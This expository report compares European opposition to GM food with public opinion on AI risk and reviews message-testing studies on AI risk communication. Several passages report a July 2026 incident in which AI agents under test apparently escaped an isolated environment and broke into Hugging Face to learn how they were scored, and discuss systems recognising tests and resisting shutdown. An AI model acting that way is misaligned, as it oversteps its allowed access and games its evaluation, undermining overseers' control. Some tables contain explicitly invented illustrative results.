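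The psychologists Wolfgang Wagner, Nicole Kronberger and Franz Seifert explain such beliefs through what they call collective symbolic coping, which applies anchoring and objectification to a whole society suddenly facing something new. People first become aware of the technology. Competing images and interpretations of it then circulate, discussion settles on a few, and eventually the technology becomes ordinary. Someone who has never studied biology can't form an opinion about a technique for inserting DNA, but can immediately form one if they think of genes as something scientists inject into a natural tomato.

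If this is right, images should fade as the public gets used to the subject, and correct answers to all three questions did rise between 1999 and 2005. But the rise was modest, and Gaskell and colleagues suggest that younger people may simply have learned more genetics at school. They also think many people first heard the idea of a tomato without genes from the interviewer. A person who says "true" may therefore be expressing unease about GM food rather than a settled belief about tomatoes. Polls about human extinction have the same problem.

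### "It's just like BSE!"

GM food reached Europe at a bad moment. British officials had spent years assuring people that beef was safe despite bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people, and the American soya arrived later that year. Bonny adds that scandals over asbestos and HIV-contaminated blood had already convinced many French people that companies and officials would ignore a health risk to protect their own interests.

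BSE (mad cow disease) became linked with genetic engineering in public discussion, although the two are unrelated. George Gaskell, who led the comparison of European and American attitudes, said in the Irish Times article *Americans are `more positive' about GM foods than Europeans* that food scares, notably BSE, had "sensitised" much of the European public. An industry speaker quoted by Just Food complained that consumers ranked GM organisms second only to BSE among food risks.

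Marris and colleagues investigated what people meant when they linked GM food to BSE. They held 55 focus group sessions in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between September 1998 and October 1999. Participants knew little about genetics and readily said so. When they said "It's just like BSE!", they were talking about how institutions behave. In their experience, officials declared things safe without admitting what they didn't know, acted late, and failed to enforce their own rules. Participants seldom argued that GM food would harm the body in the same way as BSE.

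Participants did not see BSE as an exception. The French groups talked about pig farms polluting the water in Brittany, and other groups brought up contaminated Coca-Cola or dioxins in animal feed. They drew the same conclusions from these cases about the people who would oversee GM food.

The participants who linked BSE to GM maize were judging a regulator by its record, as people in Nevada did when the Department of Energy wanted to bury nuclear waste there. Unlike people who confuse the ozone hole with global warming, they did not think that one danger led to the other, and they were not proposing to prevent BSE by banning GM maize. They could still be wrong, because a regulator that mishandled beef might handle maize well. But a leaflet explaining that all tomatoes have genes would not address their doubts about the regulator.

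Participants also asked whether insects would become resistant to maize that produces its own insecticide, whether the maize would kill harmless insects, and whether pollen would carry the new genes to other fields. They knew about insects and pollen from gardens and holidays in the countryside, and they asked these questions even in countries where the press had not raised them. Their questions exposed gaps in the expert model, as the term is used in mental models studies. Marris and colleagues point out that early expert assessments had left out some of these possibilities, and that regulators considered them only after the controversy began.

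Focus groups have limits as evidence. People who dislike GM food because it disgusts them may prefer to talk about regulators in front of strangers, since that sounds more reasonable. The participants also grew more hostile as the discussions went on and their questions went unanswered, so the transcripts may exaggerate how much they had thought about institutions beforehand. But the researchers' reading is supported by the participants' more favorable view of GM medicines, which came partly from a belief that doctors and drug regulators tested things more carefully. Someone who objected only to moving genes around would have had no reason to care who did the testing.

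But people's experience of institutions can't fully explain their opinions of GM food. In the 2001 survey, Britain was among the less hostile countries even though it had by far the most BSE, while Greece, which had hardly any, was among the most hostile. Fewer than 47 percent of Britons thought GM food was dangerous, compared with more than two-thirds of Greeks. The focus groups don't explain such differences either, because people in France and Britain made much the same arguments even though French opinion was more negative.

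Gaskell and colleagues found that Europeans' trust in industry and in scientists had risen substantially between 1999 and 2005, and that their optimism about biotechnology in general had returned to its 1991 level. Yet 58 percent of those with firm views on GM food still opposed it. Europeans saw little use in GM food but supported medical uses of biotechnology that promised a clear benefit. They remained optimistic about computers and solar power throughout, so their dislike of GM food had not spread to technology in general.

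### Disgust and the essence of a tomato

Some later researchers think distrust and a weighing of risks don't fully explain the opposition. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin surveyed Americans and reported in 2016 that 64 percent opposed genetic modification. Of the opponents, 71 percent agreed that it should be prohibited no matter how small the risks or how great the benefits. These "absolute" opponents were more disgusted by the thought of eating GM food. Disgust predicted support for legal restrictions even after the researchers controlled for people's own judgments of risk and benefit.

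In 2015, Stefaan Blancke and colleagues suggested why people might find genetically modified food disgusting. People tend to think that each living thing has a hidden essence that makes it what it is. Anyone who thinks of DNA as that essence may expect a tomato with a fish gene to be slightly like a fish. People also tend to think of nature as having purposes, so changing an organism's genes can look like interfering with a plan. Campaigners can use a picture of a tomato with a syringe in it to appeal to people who already have these intuitions.

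This account explains better than the focus groups do why the tomato image caught on, but it explains less well why many of the same people accept GM medicines. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) gives the example of the insulin that diabetics inject, which manufacturers obtain from microorganisms carrying human genetic sequences. Perhaps people overcome their disgust when the benefit is large enough, but then their opposition would not be absolute.

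People's views may also be less firm than their survey answers suggest. A person who distrusts companies may agree to a ban "no matter what" because they don't believe the questionnaire's premise that the risks are small. People in the focus groups, who could explain themselves, rarely took fixed positions for or against. The Eurobarometer of 2005 offered five reasons for buying GM food, such as better health or less pesticide. The share of people who rejected all five ranged from about 5 percent to 55 percent across countries. A universal intuition about essences would not easily explain such a wide range.

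### From the approvals freeze to the rules of 2026

European governments responded to the opposition before researchers had agreed on its causes. The EU approved no new GM products after April 1998, and in June 1999 its environment ministers turned this into an informal moratorium. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to FoodNavigator's *Europeans still largely oppose GMOs, says new report* (2006), the WTO ruled that an effective moratorium had lasted until August 2003 and broken trade rules.

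During the freeze the EU passed Directive 2001/18, which replaced its 1990 law on releasing GM organisms. The directive required companies to assess indirect and long-term effects on the environment, monitor their products after sale, and renew each approval after at most ten years. Some of these duties closely match questions raised in the focus groups, such as what would happen if harm appeared later. The opposition therefore led to a system for noticing mistakes as well as a ban. Separate rules in 2003 extended labeling.

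The directive regulated plants according to how breeders had made them. It exempted plants bred by irradiating seeds to cause random mutations, because that method had a long history of use. In 2018 the European Court of Justice confirmed that the exemption did not cover plants in which breeders had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make one small, chosen change. The two methods could produce nearly identical plants, so it is hard to see what difference in hazard would justify the different rules. Supporters of the stricter rule replied that a long safety record is itself evidence, and that newer techniques could make many more changes much faster.

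On June 17, 2026, the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1388, which partly abandons this approach for plants made with new genomic techniques, including CRISPR. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) explains that the law divides these plants into two categories.

| Category | Which plants | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
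| NGT-1 | Those with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced | Verification that the plant qualifies, then mostly the same treatment as conventional plants |
| NGT-2 | Those with more extensive or complex changes | Risk assessment and authorization under the existing GM rules |

Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't qualify for the first category, even if the genetic change is small. Parliament asked for this exclusion, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. The new rules will apply two years after the regulation enters into force.

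Opponents see the law as a retreat. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reports their complaint that Parliament failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Regnault-Roger and colleagues, who favor gene editing, complain instead that the EU still offers no such route for farm animals or microorganisms.

### Did the rules follow the hazard?

Rules for American laboratories followed the evidence fairly closely. Scientists took precautions when nobody knew how dangerous the microbes were, and the NIH relaxed them as test results came in. The public in Cambridge began with a more lurid picture of the danger, but the residents who had to write recommendations studied the evidence for months and reached conclusions close to the scientists'.

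Europe's rules for food followed the hazard much less closely. In 2016, after GM crops had been in use for two decades, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and found no good evidence that those on the market were more dangerous to eat than conventional crops. The environmental worries were better founded, because some insects and weeds did become resistant, as the focus groups had expected. The 2026 exclusion for herbicide-tolerant and insecticidal plants addresses those effects. Of all the European rules, the distinction between radiation and CRISPR looks most like a response to an image, since it depended on which method sounded like tampering.

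The danger that had worried people in 1974 remained. In 2011 two research teams revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An accident with such a virus could in principle start a pandemic, which no one expects genetically modified food to do. Flu researchers paused the work in January 2012 for about a year. The US government stopped funding some experiments of this type in 2014, then in 2017 began reviewing projects individually instead. Those measures applied only to research that the government paid for. They didn't cover privately funded research, a gap that Cambridge had closed for its own laboratories forty years earlier.

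The contrast is smaller in Europe, where a separate 1990 law on the "contained use" of GM microorganisms covers laboratories regardless of who funds them. But no pathogen experiment provoked a petition with a million signatures. One likely reason is that people buy food every day and can refuse it, whereas few ever hear about a virus laboratory. Regulators who rely on public anger to identify dangers will therefore tend to find the ones in products people buy.

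### Limits of the comparison with AI

Public anger about AI could likewise lead to strict rules for consumer products and little supervision of internal tests, such as the one in which agents broke into Hugging Face. But genetic engineering differs from AI in several ways that make it a poor guide to what will happen.

Recombinant DNA research was a small field in 1974, and much of it depended on public money. Berg and his colleagues could reach most of the relevant people with one letter, and the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants. The leading AI developers are companies competing for customers and investors, so an AI agreement like the one made at Asilomar would need another means of enforcement.

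Biologists' safety tests also produced more lasting evidence than AI developers' tests do. Biologists could feed weakened bacteria to volunteers and see whether the bacteria survived, and the result remained valid for that strain. Testing one AI model reveals less about the next, which may be more capable and better at recognizing tests. The NIH's experience therefore gives little reason to expect that early fears about AI will prove exaggerated, though it doesn't show that they are correct either.

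European shoppers who had doubts about GM food could easily buy something else, and supermarkets changed their recipes without waiting for a law. A worker whose employer adopts AI, or a patient whose hospital does, usually has no such choice. Boycotts and labels would also do little about a system that a company uses only internally. Unlike AI, the first GM crops offered consumers little benefit.

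The link with BSE (mad cow disease) is the closest parallel, but Europeans learned about their regulators from BSE, not about genetically modified maize. When an AI chatbot harms a child, the case can be evidence about the technology as well as the company, so people who generalize from it to larger dangers have more evidence than the focus group participants had.

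## What tests of AI risk messages have found

In a message test, researchers show people a few sentences or an article about AI and record the reaction, usually within minutes. The researchers control what people hear, which nobody could do during the years when opinion about the bomb and GM food was changing.

Many of the people who run these tests also want governments to regulate AI. In *Messages, frames and messengers*, a communications practitioner says they looked for a neutral organization that tests such messages for everyone in the field but found none.

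### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they had 1,063 Americans compare 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

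The researchers used maximum difference scaling, which, unlike a rating scale, forces people to choose between messages. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample.

The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared. Suppose that a message appeared 3,500 times, and people picked it as best 1,300 times and as worst 600 times. Its score would be

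(1,300 − 600) / 3,500 = 0.20

A message that people picked as best and worst equally often would score zero.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Those about children also did very well, and their scores varied less than those for any other theme. Messages about weapons did modestly well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last.

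These scores are relative. Each question produces one best and one worst message, so the 18 scores must average about zero, however persuasive the messages are. A message could therefore persuade people and still score below zero. The test also had no comparison group that read none of the messages, so it can't show whether the extinction or jobs messages changed anyone's mind.

Messages about attacks with weapons of mass destruction, which are also catastrophes, did better than messages about inequality and mental health, which are mostly present harms. The weapons messages did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The test is therefore stronger evidence against opening with extinction than against talking about catastrophe at all.

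Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One mental health message, in which a person called AI a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average, which was about zero without it. A better or worse extinction message could have made a similar difference. In the paper's detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary says it did worst in every group.

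Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of this happens with messages about AI. The first explanation fits their results poorly, since a message about weapons of mass destruction is also a reminder of death.

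An experiment from March 2024 raises doubts about a related idea, that a danger moves people more when it seems close. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes how researchers randomly assigned people to read that AI would threaten jobs in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave them no date. Those told the threat was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those told it was far off. Losing a job may be easy to imagine whatever the date, so this doesn't rule out the third explanation, but it suggests that campaigners gain little by giving an earlier date.

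Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025. News coverage of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot then led to a surge in searches for "AI suicide". Searches for "AI extinction" rose a little at the same time, which the researchers treat as a side effect of the suicide story. If they are right, news of a present harm briefly increased attention to catastrophic risk rather than reducing it, though search totals can't show whether the same people looked up both.

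Trippenbach and Scala have a stake in the question because they work at the Seismic Foundation, and their paper argues that getting policies to reduce AI risk, including catastrophic risk, requires mobilizing the public. But they write that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to rank last.

The jobs messages may not lead to much action, even though they were successful. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own work as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

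### A British trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomized trial that came closer to measuring action. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI in March 2026, and the lab measured how willing they were to act. More than a quarter signed a real petition for AI regulation.

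| Harm | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The index is probably relative too, since its top score is exactly 100, so a score of 14 probably doesn't mean that 14 percent were willing to act. The essay also doesn't break the signatures down by harm. A trial in which everyone read about extinction might have collected fewer signatures, or nearly as many.

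Messages about extinction did badly in both countries, and the finding is more convincing because the two tests used different methods. Messages about jobs did much worse in Britain than in the United States. Environmental messages beat them in Britain, but the American test didn't include any, so we can't tell whether the same would have happened there. The British trial did not cover children and AI companions, one of the strongest subjects in the American test.

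In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding request on Manifund, the lab's director promised evidence that AI safety campaigners and their funders could use immediately. The lab had planned to split participants into eight groups and test messages about different harms, including job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk.

The essay finds the same pattern outside surveys. About 300 people joined a London march against extinction risk in February 2026, the biggest protest yet by the campaign group PauseAI. The organizers called it a major step forward. In the same period, a petition against a proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project ended soon afterward. The comparison is unfair to the marchers, because signing a petition takes much less time than marching, and people in the town had a particular decision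 they could change.

### Focus groups and the Hugging Face break-in

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research company Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups that tested messages about AI risk with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a script as they listen to it. The first round was on July 28 and 29, and the second on August 13 and 20. While this testing was under way, the full extent of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents became public.

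The script began with current problems: jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy. It then covered emerging problems, followed by future ones, including people using AI to cause catastrophic harm or gain power over others, and AI threatening humans on its own. It ended with things the government could do.

In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in, which it calls "a real case of science fiction becoming science reality". Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that talk of catastrophe no longer seemed like fearmongering to them.

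The explanation is plausible. Someone who distrusts AI executives can dismiss their warnings as marketing, as about a quarter of people did in the Politico poll, but a break-in that happened is harder to dismiss. However, the report gives no sample sizes, scores or control group, so the size of the effect is unknown. It also doesn't name a sponsor.

The company also changed other parts of the script. The claim that AI is making people dumber hadn't worked because users did not think it was happening to them, so the new script said instead that AI is dehumanizing. It also admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and participants then brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Any of these changes could have helped. Acknowledging the films might have mattered a good deal, because some people reject a danger when it reminds them of a film.

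Engagious argues that the order of the script won people's trust before catastrophe came up. The report describes no group that heard about the future problems first, so the focus groups can't confirm this. People may also rate a message more positively simply because it comes later. *Gambling products are designed to be addictive* (2026), a British experiment on gambling warnings, found that participants rated messages more positively when they happened to see them later in the session. If the same is true of AI messages, the script's final passages had an advantage unrelated to their content.

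The script proposed six policies:

- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- AI companies report worrying incidents.
- Companies have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.
- The United States tightens export controls on AI chips.
- States can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens get more say over data centers.

In the first round, participants supported these policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The break-in made catastrophe more believable, but it wasn't needed to win support for a kill switch or incident reports. People may have had other reasons to support them, such as distrust of the companies.

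Polling makes the support for an off switch plausible. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters in which 86 percent of all respondents and 83 percent of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. That question asked only whether people agreed. On most other policies, the institute asked people to choose between a proposal and the strongest objection to it. Support for government oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on how the question described it. A change of wording can therefore move support by as much as 19 points before anyone has read a persuasive message.

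Conservatives in the focus groups accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some conservative men feared that American rules would not bind China, and most of the men supported a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the measures but doubted that anyone would enforce them, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

Engagious also tested a script that praised AI, and participants did not believe much of it. They doubted its promises of longer lives and more food, and they didn't see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. This was only one script, though, and an AI company with an advertising budget might write a better one.

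### Fearful and hopeful articles

Communicators have to choose a script's tone as well as its order. In a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about catastrophic risk from AI. All three explained that bad actors could misuse very powerful AI or that people could lose control of it. The fearful article dealt only with the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

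The fearful article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9 percent of those who read the fearful article chose 7, for extremely high risk, compared with 2 percent of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. But readers found the fearful article less credible, which limited its effect.

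The article's tone had less effect on support for regulation. All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. With about 300 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

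The fearful article most increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People who felt hopeful after reading were less likely to want a pause. This makes sense, because someone who has just read that researchers are making good progress has less reason to stop them.

Roniger suggests that the hopeful article did well at building support for regulation because it made people think regulation would work. Support was higher among people who believed this and among people who felt more fear. These links are weaker evidence than the comparison between articles, because the experiment didn't randomly assign beliefs or feelings. Someone who already favored regulation might expect it to work for that reason.

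She also advises caution. She wrote only one article for each of the three tones, so other differences between the articles could have influenced the results. She says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Lightspeed Grants funded the research.

Still, someone campaigning for a pause would choose the fearful article, while someone campaigning to create a regulator could choose any of the three and might prefer one that readers find credible.

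### An evening at Harvard

People hear much more at a public event than they can read in an article. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. He talked for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

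*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on surveys given to an audience before and after a public event. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them.

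People who knew less about the subject changed more:

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The drop among experts comes from just two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been more open to one of the objections, that systems trained on human writing may be easier to align with human values, but the drop could equally be due to chance.

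Agreement that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority started at 93 percent, which left little room to rise, and reached 96 percent. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 percent.

The attendees had chosen to hear a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their average estimate beforehand was about three times that of AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The study had no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. Forty people filled in the first survey but not the second. If those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the remaining answers would exaggerate its effect. Even in an anonymous poll, people who had just heard an hour of argument may have given the answer they thought the organizers wanted.

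*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a second, larger before-and-after study, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about AI risk. Every story raised concern. Reading about a danger and then answering questions about it seems to raise concern quite reliably, but these studies give much less evidence about whether the concern lasts.

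Asking people how much a text has changed their views is less reliable still. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and family, each read one of four short texts. Afterward, 79 percent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risk and 81 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But the answer options included three degrees of "more" and only one of "less". People are also poor judges of what has changed their minds, and the study had no comparison group that read something unrelated.

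Of the four texts in Wilson's study, a story about gradually losing control of AI had the highest average effect on concern, and an explanation of how AI can take its goals too literally had the lowest. The differences between the texts were small enough to be due to chance.

### Testing a combined message

None of these studies shows whether it helps to combine present harms and catastrophic risk in one message. Trippenbach and colleagues tested the two subjects separately, and Roniger's mixed article combined fear with hope, not present harms with catastrophic risk. Engagious used a combined message but did not test its parts separately. Searches found no randomized test from 2026 that compares a combined message with each of its parts alone.

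Such a test would need four groups. One would read about present harms, one about catastrophe, one about both, and one about something unrelated. The texts should be equally long, because otherwise the third group would simply read more about AI than the others. Suppose that the researchers then offered everyone a real petition for independent testing of AI systems, with these invented results:

| What people read | Share who signed |
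|---|---|
| Something unrelated | 20% |
| Present harms | 27% |
| Catastrophe | 23% |
| Both | 32% |

The present harms text added 7 points and the catastrophe text added 3. If the two effects added up, 30 percent of the third group would sign. A result of 32 percent would suggest that the two subjects slightly reinforce each other. A result of 25 percent would mean that mentioning catastrophe had put off some people whom the present harms text would have persuaded.

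The researchers would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 27 and 32 percent, and nearly 15,000 to detect the extra 2 points of reinforcement. The smaller test is enough for a campaign, which mainly needs to know whether adding a warning about catastrophe to a leaflet about jobs gains or loses signatures.

The researchers couldn't tell from signatures alone whether the combined text had confused people. They would also have to ask them what independent testing would prevent, and why.

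### A message about the off switch

The following example shows how someone could write and test a message about the belief that a program does only what it is told and that people can always switch it off. Wilson often heard a version of this from friends and family, who asked why a machine without desires would act unpredictably. He found that explaining how AI can take goals too literally often helped in conversation, but the text about this came last in his study. The example therefore uses an incident instead.

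> Companies train today's AI systems until they get good results, and nobody writes out each step the systems take. Many people think a computer program does only what someone tells it to do, which is roughly true of a calculator but not of these systems. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some AI agents could hack. The agents got out of a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. People can switch off an AI system if they notice the problem in time and can reach every computer it runs on. Experts disagree about how likely future systems are to resist being switched off. California already makes large AI companies report serious safety incidents. Congress could require the same nationwide, along with outside tests before release and regular shutdown drills. You can ask your representative whether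 they support that.

The paragraphs cover the cause, the evidence, the uncertainty and what readers can do, in that order. The message leaves out jobs and children, because losing a job to AI doesn't explain why a shutdown might fail. It also leaves out extinction, because the belief is about whether people can control AI, and the incident is directly relevant to that.

The first test is to have people think aloud as they read the message. The team might recruit ten readers, including some who have said they would just unplug a dangerous AI and some who distrust government regulation. Each reads and comments on one sentence at a time. The interviewer doesn't explain or defend the text, and if the reader goes quiet, asks only, "What are you thinking now?" At the end, the reader puts the message away and retells it as if to a neighbor.

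Suppose that the readers respond like this:

| What a reader says | Problem | Possible revision |
|---|---|---|
| "Agents? Like spies?" | An unfamiliar term | Write "AI systems" |
| "Well, somebody told them to hack" | The test sounds like permission for the break-in | Check what instructions the systems had, then say how the break-in went beyond them |
| "If the experts can't agree, it can't be serious" | The reader takes disagreement as reassurance | Add that a shutdown drill is useful whichever experts are right |
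| "So it's alive and it wanted out" | The message has suggested consciousness | Say that a system doesn't need feelings to do something its makers did not intend |

The second reader has a point. The team should not claim that nobody told the systems to attack Hugging Face unless the investigations of the break-in support it. If the record is unclear, a different incident would be better. Removing human-like phrases such as "find out" probably wouldn't be enough for the last reader, since such wording made almost no difference to participants' beliefs about control in the experiment by Hou and colleagues.

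To find out how common each misunderstanding is, the team could survey 1,000 people. Half, chosen at random, would read the revised message, and the rest would read an equally long text about how companies use AI in offices. Everyone would then mark each statement in the same list as true or false. The list should include both kinds, so that nobody can score well by agreeing with everything.

| Statement | Correct answer | Correct after office text | Correct after message |
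|---|---|---|---|
| Developers write out each step an AI system takes | False | 40% | 66% |
| An AI system must be conscious to do something its makers did not intend | False | 48% | 59% |
| A company could fail to stop an AI system because it noticed the problem too late | True | 70% | 85% |
| Experts agree that future AI systems will resist a shutdown | False | 60% | 61% |
| Nobody can switch off today's AI systems | False | 81% | 68% |

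With 500 people in each group, differences of less than about 6 points could easily be chance. In these invented results, readers learned about training, consciousness and late detection from the message, but their idea of what experts think did not change. The message also left an extra 13 percent of readers either believing the false claim that AI systems are already impossible to switch off or unsure about it.

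A campaigner who measured only concern would probably have counted that last result as a success. The team should correct the message, perhaps by adding that companies routinely switch AI systems off, and then test the new version on different people.

People can also answer true-or-false questions correctly by remembering the message's wording, so the survey should include a case that the message never mentioned. For example, the team could describe a hospital whose managers say their AI system is safe because they can turn it off, then ask what else a patient should want to know. Someone who has understood the message might ask whether the staff would notice a problem in time, or how the wards would run without the system. A person who asks only whether the AI has feelings hasn't understood the message. The team could ask the same people a similar question a month later to find out how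 much they still understand.

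## Whether merging wins support for the right safety measures

Campaigners who want to prevent an AI catastrophe have to decide whether to talk about chatbots, jobs and electricity bills as well. A combined message might win over people who would never sign a petition about extinction, but those people might then demand a law that does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

The case that merging helps has four premises:

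1. Present harms reach more people than catastrophic risk does.
2. People who worry about present harms come to support measures that also reduce catastrophic risk.
3. Their support is strong enough to change the law.
4. Campaigners do not lose the public's trust along the way.

All four have to be true. Wide support for testing AI systems, for example, is of little use if no legislator acts on it. People who think merging hinders safety have four objections:

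- People favor remedies that fit their picture of the cause, so worry about children leads to rules about children.
- Once a government has fixed the harms voters can see, they stop asking for more.
- Exaggerated claims make people ignore later warnings.
- AI becomes a partisan issue, and one party blocks every measure.

### Who worries and who acts

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. In its September poll, about the same share were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. People can expect job cuts without worrying about them, but these figures don't suggest that far fewer people worry about catastrophe than about jobs.

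Present harms have a clearer advantage when people have to choose between messages or act on them. Americans who compared short messages found those about jobs the most compelling and those about extinction the least. Messages about extinction also did badly in the British trial that offered a real petition.

One likely reason is that people can see how a present harm might affect them personally. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a survey of 1,330 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), found that 41 percent of employed Americans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates on communication, met young union members in Michigan who feared for careers they had just begun.

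The first premise therefore holds better for action than for worry. Campaigners who talk about jobs are unlikely to find many more people who are worried, but they may find people who are more willing to act.

### Seven measures and the worries behind them

What people are ready to do depends on what they think is wrong. The table lists beliefs that people express in interviews and surveys, the measures we infer those beliefs would support, and our assessment of whether each measure would make loss of control less likely.

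| Measure | Worries that lead people to it | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits for chatbots | Harm to children | None: adults and companies keep using the same system |
| Labeling of AI content | Fraud, fake videos, misinformation | Very little: a system acting against its makers' wishes could leave off the label |
| Incident reporting | Distrust of companies, hacking, chatbots that hurt people | Some, if companies must also report failures in internal tests |
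| Independent testing | Distrust of companies, errors, bias, machines escaping control | Substantial if testers look for dangerous behavior and can delay a release; less if the system recognizes the test |
| Shutdown requirements | Machines escaping control | Substantial if someone notices the problem in time and can reach every copy |
| Chip controls | China, hostile armies, terrorists | Indirect: fewer developers can build the most capable systems, but those with chips carry on |
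| A pause in development | Lost jobs, the speed of change, extinction | Potentially the largest, if it covers every leading developer and researchers use the time well |

Messages about chatbots harming children work well, but the measure that follows most directly from them is an age limit, which does nothing about loss of control. A mother who has read about a chatbot and a suicidal teenager may campaign for an age limit and get it. Her son can no longer use the chatbot, but engineers at the company still give the same model access to the company's servers.

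Either danger can lead someone to support independent testing. Testers could use the same access to a model to check whether it encourages self-harm and whether it breaks out of a closed test environment. But the law has to require both tests. If legislators wrote it after a campaign about children, it might cover only what chatbots tell children, so small differences in wording probably matter more in a bill than in a leaflet.

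### Do people choose the remedy that fits?

In the climate surveys, people who blamed warming on pollution in general wanted broad pollution controls, which supports the objection that people choose remedies to fit their idea of the cause. The talk about AI and jobs follows the same pattern. At a Newsweek event described by Mills, someone asked Mamo how politicians could respond to workers' fears. He admitted that they had no robust answer yet, and mentioned training and possible rules on layoffs caused by AI, neither of which would make it easier to stop a dangerous system.

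Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at the same event that existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk. One reason is that nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. Persily also mentioned testing before release and incident reporting as safeguards.

Stories about AI may also narrow what policymakers consider. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifesto-style texts by people who stress existential risk, people who want to speed up AI, and critics who stress present harms. It concludes that each group's assumptions could crowd other approaches out of policymaking. Because the study is based on texts, it shows how this might happen but not how often it does.

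Voters could choose a remedy in November 2026, when 41 local ballots included questions about data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The side against development won 40 of them. People objected to higher electricity bills, water use and environmental damage, and some in focus groups called the buildings "soulless". When pollsters explained that data centers help run satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that those already worked fine.

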